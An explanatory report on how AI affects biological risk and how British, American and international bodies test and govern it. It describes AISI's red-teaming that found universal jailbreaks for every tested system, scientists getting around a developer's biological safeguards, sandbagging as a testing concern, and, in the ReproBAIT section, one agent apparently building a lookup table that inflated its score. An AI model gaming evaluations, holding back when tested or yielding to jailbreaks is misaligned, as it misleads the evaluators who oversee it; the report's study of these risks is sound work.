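# Do international AI governance bodies address biological risks, and how do they divide the work?

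## What biological risks does AI raise, and where can an institution act on them?

Scientists now routinely use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, plan experiments and look for drugs and vaccines. The same abilities might help someone make a toxin or start an epidemic, and governments and AI companies now list this among the most serious risks of advanced AI. No single institution is responsible for this risk, and several of the arrangements that address it are much older than today's AI systems. National AI institutes, which are government-backed, study and test what advanced AI can do. Health authorities watch for outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans biological weapons. Many companies that make synthetic DNA check the orders they receive.

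### Misuse, accident and two kinds of AI system

Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge, while biosafety means preventing accidents with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, makes a similar distinction. Most of the research on AI's biological risks concerns misuse, but a well-meaning researcher who trusts a model too much could also cause harm.

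Users who intend harm and users who don't can look alike from the outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic described working scientists who had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. A third possibility, an AI system that starts a dangerous project by itself, remains hypothetical. There is no public evidence of such a case, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

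The risk depends as much on the kind of AI system as on the intent. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, including some in biology. It can explain, plan and troubleshoot in plain language, so the usual worry is that it could help people with little training do things that specialists already know how to do. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The worry about these tools is mostly about what experts could do with them, and about designs that do not exist in nature.

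General-purpose models and biological tools are becoming less separate, because AI agents (general-purpose models that carry out multi-step work with other software) can now operate biological tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers this combination in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An institution whose remit covers only one kind of system could miss risks that arise when they are used together.

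### What the experiments on uplift found

Researchers measure the risk from general-purpose models mainly as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Early studies found almost no uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage. They also cite an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both tested plans on paper, with models that are now several generations old.

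The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet with AI tools blocked (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

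The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference.

That is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The partial results favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success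 on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no effect and a modest hindrance, and it makes a large effect unlikely for these models and users.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit from AI, on tasks that need only a computer. It gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a technical background each worked under one condition. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts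 had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In that study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. In the one problem set where AI brought no gain, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage, which would mean that part of the uplift came from finding the right source. An error in the instructions for that set makes this explanation less certain.

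Together, the studies suggest that models of that generation helped novices substantially with knowledge and planning but only a little with finishing the work by hand. The figures 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things.

The studies also did not test the models of late 2026. Hong's participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added during the trial. Zhang's used o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4, along with some others. All of these models are now more than a year old. The laboratory trial's set-up could also have raised or lowered the measured benefit of using AI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so participants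 had freer access than ordinary customers, but they had only four hours of training in how to use the models. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain the means or complete a whole project.

A later reanalysis suggests that the age of the models mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The task begins with a planning step that needs no laboratory skill. In the original analysis, 56 participants in the AI group passed this step and only 12 went on to succeed, so poor laboratory skill seemed to be the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had worked from a plan that could succeed,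 which makes the success rate among them 41%, about twice the apparent rate of 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They concede that people with a bad plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Better advice also may not lead to better laboratory results, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

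The newest test leaves that gap open. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection compared how well novices could draw up a plan on paper with its model, Beam, and with another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the people who used Beam scored lower. The sample was small, and comparing a model with a rival can show what its release would add, but not how much more either model helps than an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

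### How large is the risk?

Two American institutions assessed the evidence in 2025, and a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, was the less alarmed of the two. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that existing biological AI tools could design toxins, a threat of local scale, but could model only some of the features that make a pathogen more harmful. No existing tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset sufficient to train one to do so. Even with a design, physical production remained a serious bottleneck.

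The more urgent assessment is RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published on the last day of the year. Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three general-purpose models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recreating a known virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already help a motivated person develop a biological weapon.

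Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides examined different things. The committee put chatbots and other general-purpose models outside its scope, as the National Academies state in the introduction, and did not intend a threat assessment. It asked whether specialised tools could design something new, while RAND's researchers asked whether a chatbot could explain existing knowledge, so both could be right. A regulator that cited the committee's findings as evidence that chatbots are harmless would be misusing them.

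Researchers still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. This is the know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and that written instructions convey poorly. Chan and colleagues still consider it a substantial barrier. Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments rely on it too heavily, and argue from past cases that the elements of success in a technical project can be put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor basis for a security strategy.

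The results of Hong's trial partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Almost no one in either group completed the whole core sequence. The notebooks suggest that bad advice explains some of those failures, though how many is unknown. On balance, the barrier looks real but lower than the early null results implied, and better advice from models is likely to lower it further.

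Some scientists think that the public debate overstates the danger. A member of the National Academies' committee, writing in The Connected Ideas Project, called the truth "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the usual accounts of AI and biotechnology. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, asked whether some of the wider alarm about AI was hype ahead of a stock-market listing, and guessed that the answer lay somewhere in the middle. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people play down what AI can currently do in biology. The substantive argument for this view is that a design on a screen is only a prediction. Somebody has to build and test it, and many designs will not work.

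That argument is still persuasive, particularly for biological tools, but it has weakened somewhat since 2025. Researchers have since used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of them worked in the laboratory. The committee's finding that no tool could design a virus therefore no longer holds in general. But these viruses are small and similar to known ones, and no published study has shown AI designing a working new human pathogen.

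The help AI gives also varies by user, which averages over novices don't show. A lone amateur may gain information and still fail in the lab, while an organised group can pool skills and put the same information to use. A person with some university biology may gain more than a complete beginner by asking better questions and noticing bad answers. States gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement on top of trained staff and good facilities could matter more than a large one for an amateur. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, to report results separately for different kinds of user. The published trials mostly cover lone amateurs.

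### Where an institution can act

Someone could intervene at several points between a user's question to an AI model and an outbreak. The earliest is the model itself. A developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who has access, and an outside body can test whether these safeguards work. They suit models that run on a company's own servers. They are much less suited to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the models after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

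Institutions can act on biological data before a model is trained. A tool can learn little about dangerous viruses without suitable data, so the National Academies recommend watching datasets for early signs of new capabilities and testing for a specific capability when the relevant kind of data becomes available. Those who hold or fund such data can also restrict them. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but researchers later found that this was not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

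The next point where an institution can act is the DNA order, when a design becomes a physical molecule. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before delivery. It works regardless of which AI system, if any, the customer used. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service observes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. However, current screening tools might fail to recognise some sequences designed with AI.

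Institutions can license laboratory work, inspect premises and control access to dangerous biological agents and equipment. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), an article on the RAND website, includes better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment among its priorities. Automation complicates this oversight. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built, stocked and repaired the system, and the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous there. But such a laboratory supplies part of the skill its user lacks, and the sceptics count on that lack of skill as a barrier.

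The last two points where an institution can act come after a pathogen is released. Disease surveillance can catch an outbreak early, and vaccines, treatments and an investigation into the source can limit it. Neither surveillance nor response depends on knowing whether AI played a part, or whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The United Kingdom has put new money into this work through its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026. The lab will at first concentrate on earlier detection and faster medical countermeasures, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's announcement.

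No single point of intervention is enough, and how much weight each deserves depends partly on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Controls on laboratories and DNA orders protect most if hands-on skill is the main barrier, while safeguards on models matter more if the main barrier is knowledge. The evidence is inconclusive, so a layered defence is sensible, and RAND recommends one. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists its layers as restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response.

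### Five jobs, and what it means to have one

At any of these points an institution might be doing one of five different jobs.

- Assessing the science: gathering and weighing the evidence on what AI can do in biology, as the National Academies' committee did.
- Testing models: running evaluations on particular systems.
- Setting standards: writing down how to test a model or screen an order, so that different organisations do it in the same way.
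- Making and enforcing rules: deciding what others must do, and acting when they do not.
- Paying: funding research, tests, safeguards or preparedness.

For open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues use three groups: those who build and fund AI, those who evaluate it and set standards, and those who implement and enforce. The finer split used here is more useful for biology because bodies in the middle group can differ in their access and authority. A body that can summarise the literature may have no access to an unreleased model, and a body that tests models may have no authority to decide what counts as a pass.

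For each job, it also helps to distinguish an institution's mandate, powers and activities. A mandate is the task a law, treaty or government has given the institution. It may name biology or include it under CBRN, the usual grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in AI policy. A power is the ability to make others do something, such as hand over a model, stop a sale or pay a fine. An activity is work the institution has carried out.

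The American rules on DNA orders show how far an institution's mandate, activity and leverage can differ. The policy of November 2026 gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, a mandate to write the screening standards and the tests for suppliers, but this does not guarantee that NIST will write them. The leverage comes from federal research money, so the purchasing requirement does not apply to buyers who take none. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain listed agents and toxins.

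## What do the British and American AI institutes do about biology?

Governments have built new institutions to test AI models. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both institutes' mandates include biology. They can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them, and they cannot block the release.

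### AISI's place in government

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has tested models since that November. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute should study, ahead of cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute does not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change, so for biology the new name mostly confirmed what the institute was already doing.

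AISI's Chem-Bio team does this work. It includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning engineers, behavioural scientists and specialists in chemical and biological policy, according to AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline. Recruits need high-level security clearance. AISI planned to greatly expand the range and complexity of the team's evaluations over the following year, and wanted the new virologist to help test specialised biological models as well as general-purpose ones. AISI's earlier published results are mainly about language models, so testing specialised models would partly close the gap between what it has published on each kind.

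AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model, order a developer to change one or block a release. It tells applicants that it has access to several frontier models (the most advanced of their time) before release, but developers give this access voluntarily. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, for instance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that his company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. If a developer stopped cooperating, AISI might be able to test its models only after release, as any customer can.

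AISI's influence comes from its findings. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the Chem-Bio team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, who can use them in decisions about releases, research and policy.

### How AISI tests what a model knows

Most of the public evidence on AISI's methods is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of work on more than 30 systems. AISI published it on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), and it covers models released up to October 2025. Its results are now a year old, and models from late 2026 may well do better.

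The simplest test is a written exam. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, the output of scientific software, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Keeping the questions private makes them less likely to appear in a model's training data. As a baseline, people with doctorates or comparable professional experience took the same exam and scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

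In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the biologists. Models first outscored them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher. These percentages are relative to the biologists' score, so "60% higher" on the biology exam means roughly 61% of the marks against the biologists' 38%.

Working out why a novice's experiment failed takes a different skill from recalling facts, so AISI uses some of its questions to ask models for advice on common laboratory problems. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this kind. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The best model scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' score.

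AISI also has a version of the test with pictures, because beginners often cannot describe what they see. The questions might show bacterial colonies in a dish, signs of contamination or the display of an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three tasks, and models did not beat them until mid-2025.

These results are good evidence that models give better written answers than a typical specialist does under exam conditions, but weaker evidence about what happens in the lab. An exam question already includes the relevant observation, whereas a novice in the lab may not notice it or may photograph the wrong thing. Marking is also a problem because other AI models grade many of the answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of these graders is still a large part of its work on methods.

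### From answers to plans and people

In a longer kind of test, the model must write a complete protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A grading system scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing, so the plan could not work. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. AISI had some of these tried in a laboratory to check that the scores reflected how well the protocols worked, a step that most paper-based evaluations leave out.

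AISI then tests the models with people. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. AISI reports that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

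The ratio is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices on computer-based biology problems. The tasks and participants differed, so the match may be partly luck, but both results point to a large benefit for work on paper.

AISI's evidence on laboratory work is weaker. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could reflect motivation, since persistent people would probably ask more questions and do better anyway. AISI's report gives no success rate for a comparison group. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues had a comparison group and found no clear difference on its main measure, so it deserves more weight on this question, at least for the models of mid-2025.

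Agent tests measure what a model can do with software and no human help. AISI asked models to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists routinely use in genetic engineering. To do this, a model must find the right sequences in online databases and assemble them into a design file. By late 2025, models could find sequences from only high-level instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thought this help might cut plasmid design from weeks to days.

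AISI concedes that its tests may generally underestimate models' capabilities, because better software around a model often improves its results. A model could also deliberately hold back when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can do this when told to, but AISI had found no case of a model doing so on purpose during its testing runs. AISI also keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from checking those results.

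### How well do the safeguards hold?

A capable model poses less risk if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. AISI's experts test this by posing as attackers and trying to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. A successful attack is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

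An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack on the biological safeguards of one leading model, but more than 7 hours for another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take much longer. It also notes that a model that complies may still not give accurate information that a novice could use.

This improvement came after several companies added further protections, including real-time monitoring of conversations. AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, so it may have contributed, but the published figures cannot show how much. The figures also do not represent the whole industry. Some recent systems still gave way to basic attacks, and biology was one of the best-defended subjects. In AISI's data, a model's capability had almost no relationship to how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance depended mainly on how much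 work a company had put into its defences.

Safeguards are weakest in open-weight models because users can remove them. AISI saw early signs that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can help, but thought it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice.

At the time of the report, outside estimates put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap has held, people can probably now download models with much of the biological ability that AISI measured in 2025. AISI argues that protecting the leading models is still worthwhile because it gives governments time to prepare between when defenders learn of a capability and when anyone can cheaply use it. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how governments use that time.

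### Can an AI agent rebuild a restricted tool?

AISI's biology results from October 2026 concern a different kind of safeguard. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a scientific paper but limit access to the tool by keeping its code and trained model private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether a coding agent (a general-purpose model that writes and runs programs) could recreate such a tool from the paper.

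The researchers chose three tools: ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences to fit a given structure; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures; and an unnamed private tool for designing molecules. Each agent got the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and no internet connection, along with either the full paper or only the abstract. A separate system then compared the agent's tool with the original on a single measure, where 100% means equal performance. Each agent attempted each tool three times with the full paper and three times with only the abstract.

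The agents did well on the two simpler tools, the private tool and ProteinMPNN. All four (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8) roughly matched the private tool, with average scores between 99.2% and 101.6%. On ProteinMPNN, average scores with the full paper ranged from 76.7% for Qwen3.8 to 109.5% for Claude Opus 5. Each attempt cost little, averaging $12.73 for the private tool and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN.

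An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it knew which measure would be used and could concentrate on it, while the original developers had wider aims. The score for the private tool also had little room to rise, so a good copy and an excellent one would score about the same.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed, with average scores of about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a generative model. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% at best, and in its two best attempts almost all of the structures lacked one of the two common building patterns in natural proteins. Those simpler shapes may have made a high score easier to get. An institute that reported only the scores would have wrongly announced a success, which is a good reason for experts to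 examine what a model produced.

The results suggest that leaving technical details out of a publication is weak protection for the simpler tools. On ProteinMPNN, the agents scored only about 5 to 9 percentage points lower on average with the abstract alone than with the full paper, and for the private tool the full paper gave no advantage. These differences are rough because there were only three attempts per condition.

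Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude more cautiously that developers may need to take more care over what they release. One reason for caution is that the agents may have seen the public code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 in training. The researchers found moderate evidence of this, which varied between agents. Another is that the researchers gave the agents the original training data, which someone trying to copy a tool with private data would not have. The study therefore leaves the case for restricting sensitive data largely intact.

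The team also tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. The refusal showed that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it left AISI unable to measure the model's underlying ability. To measure it, AISI would probably need the developer's help or a version with fewer restrictions.

### Who does the rest of the work in Britain?

AISI can show that a model helps people with dangerous biology, but it does not help detect outbreaks or make vaccines. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, will do some of that work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit that uses advanced AI to counter natural or deliberate biological threats.

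The Lab was still a plan when the government announced it. The government named partners but no director, site or opening date, and said it would give details of a scientific advisory committee later. As partners, OpenAI and Anthropic committed model access and computing or technical support, Google DeepMind agreed to collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, offered its models and expertise.

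The Lab's announced tasks do not include testing AI models, and nothing in the announcement takes that job away from AISI. Keeping the two separate is probably for the best, because a British tester has to assess models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Lab will rely on contributions from both companies. It would have a conflict of interest if it also did the testing. The drawback is that the people who find a new risk and the people who build the defence will work in different organisations and will have to keep each other informed.

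The older agencies keep their roles. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, assigns a lead department to each part of the national strategy. The following summary draws on that report and the announcement of the Lab.

| Body | Part of the work |
|---|---|
| AISI | Tests AI models and their safeguards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Will develop AI tools for detection and medical countermeasures |
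| Cabinet Office | Coordinates the strategy, monitors threats and runs national exercises |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Leads on responsible innovation, including guidance on synthesis screening |
| UK Health Security Agency | Leads on disease surveillance and rapid diagnostics |
| Animal and Plant Health Agency | Prepares for outbreaks in animals and plants |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Does defence research and works with AISI on the risks of advanced AI |
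| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Will work with the Lab on emergencies and on regulating AI-designed medicines |
| Home Office | Leads on biological security at the border and works on the security of pathogens and toxins |

Some of these bodies already use AI. The UK Health Security Agency uses biological AI tools to help study drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict which strains of bird flu might infect people. The Cabinet Office runs a Biothreats Radar, which combines government data and public information on outbreaks for 14 departments and agencies. Officials used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

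British officials have considered giving this system more legal force. In the July report, Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, planned to look at options for legislation on several biosecurity matters, including the dual-use risks of AI in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". It also planned to publish a second Frontier AI Trends Report within a year. The announcement of the Lab a few months later suggests that biosecurity remains a priority, though it contains no promise of a law.

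### CAISI and the rest of Washington

Biology was already on CAISI's agenda when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it asked the public how developers should build and use AI models for chemistry and biology responsibly. Batalis and Venkatram (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied in *RFI Response*, noting that the institute had recognised the promise of these tools for biomedical research in its request.

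In 2024 the institute also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, so that agencies with classified knowledge could help test models for national-security risks. Without such help, a technical agency may know how to test a model but not which biological answers should cause concern.

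In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new mandate lists biosecurity among the risks that CAISI should evaluate, alongside cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Britain's institute also kept biology in its remit when it was renamed.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the following month, gave CAISI the more specific task of building and updating evaluations of AI for national security, together with national security agencies and research institutions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, welcomes this as a biosecurity provision within the plan's national security section. The plan also covers screening of DNA orders, which is a separate job for suppliers, research funders and other parts of government.

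CAISI and its predecessor have published some biological evaluations. Two date from late 2024, when the predecessor and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology and other subjects before release. Those models are now far behind the best available, so the reports are more useful as a record of how the institutes worked than as a guide to present risk.

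There have been other signs of activity since then. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a biology research and development contract with CAISI and briefings for CAISI's staff. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes NIST and CAISI's work on AI and biosecurity as critical and urges lawmakers to fund it. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra recalls that, before moving to RAND, she worked at NIST to build up the government's capacity to test models for national-security weaknesses. These sources are evidence that work is under way, but they don't report CAISI's findings, which a reader would need to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

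SecureBio built the ReproBAIT test with AISI, did research for CAISI and joined a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. Few organisations have the right mix of skills, so it makes sense for governments to share one. But a mistake in its methods could affect several governments' assessments at once, and they might take each other's similar results as independent confirmation.

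Several other parts of the American government also deal with the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, handles export controls on technology, and SecureBio presented its work to one of the bureau's advisory committees in 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Guerra held a post, has worked on biosecurity too. As with DNA orders, one body does the technical work and another has the power to act on it. CAISI's task in the Action Plan is to build evaluations, and it doesn't include deciding whether a company may sell the model.

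### Access, publication and the power to delay

Both institutes have tested unreleased models from leading developers, by agreement with those companies. The companies get free expert testing, sometimes informed by classified knowledge, and can influence the terms. A developer can decide how early to hand over a model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, and each choice affects what testers can find. A week with a finished model is long enough to test it on exam questions but far too short for a study of novices using it in a laboratory.

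AISI names the models it tests in some publications but not in others. The Trends Report shows progress across the field without naming models, and AISI says its purpose is to describe trends, not to compare developers. Leaving out the names probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but customers and members of parliament cannot learn from the report which systems were vulnerable to basic attacks. ReproBAIT does name the models, as did the American institute in its joint tests with AISI in 2024. Naming models is more useful to the public, and it is the only one of the two practices that puts any pressure on developers with poor safeguards.

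Neither institute can delay a model's release. If AISI found that a new model gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it could tell the developer, ministers and allied governments, or publish a warning, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. A company with a reputation to protect might well wait, and a private warning before release could achieve more than a fine after it. But this works less well with developers that don't want to cooperate, which are the ones that most need a regulator.

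Companies also help set the standard for judging their models, because AISI assesses models against the developers' own risk thresholds as well as its own tests. A company can therefore set the level at which a biological capability counts as dangerous, give AISI the model to measure, and then decide for itself what to do if the model has reached that level.

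## Do the AI institutes work on biology together, and where does China stand?

The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members test models together and write guidance for other evaluators, but they have not published a joint test of biological risk. Only the British and American institutes are known to have tested the same model's biological abilities side by side. China is not a member of the Network, although Chinese companies release some of the most capable open-weight models.

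### From safety to measurement

Governments agreed to form the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The meeting's priorities were the risks of synthetic content such as faked images, the testing of foundation models (also called general-purpose models), and risk assessment, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content.

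Biology was not among the Network's priorities. The American government left it to its own national-security taskforce, which it presented in the same announcement, while the Network took on subjects its members could discuss more openly.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are the same ten as in November 2024. Germany and Italy backed the plan in Seoul but have no seats of their own. The EU takes part through its AI Office.

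In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became coordinator, a role that AISI says runs through 2026. The UK government called the change a "re-focus" on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, and said that public trust is vital to AI adoption. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, placed the change in a wider pattern, since the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute, CAISI, changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

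The Network's name now describes its method instead of its goal. Its 2024 mission statement referred to a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", but its later announcements are mostly about measurement. That can still include biology, because a test of laboratory skills is also a measurement. But a group that exists to improve methods has less reason to take up any particular danger, and its members may want different things from it. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the American institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

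The change of name probably did not alter the Network's work much. All three of its joint tests took place under the old name and were already mainly about method.

### Three joint tests, none of them on biology

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024. The institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public question sets covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The general-knowledge set includes some biology questions at the level of a student's exam, but the testers used the set to compare the model's performance across languages. They did not test whether the model could help someone cause biological harm.

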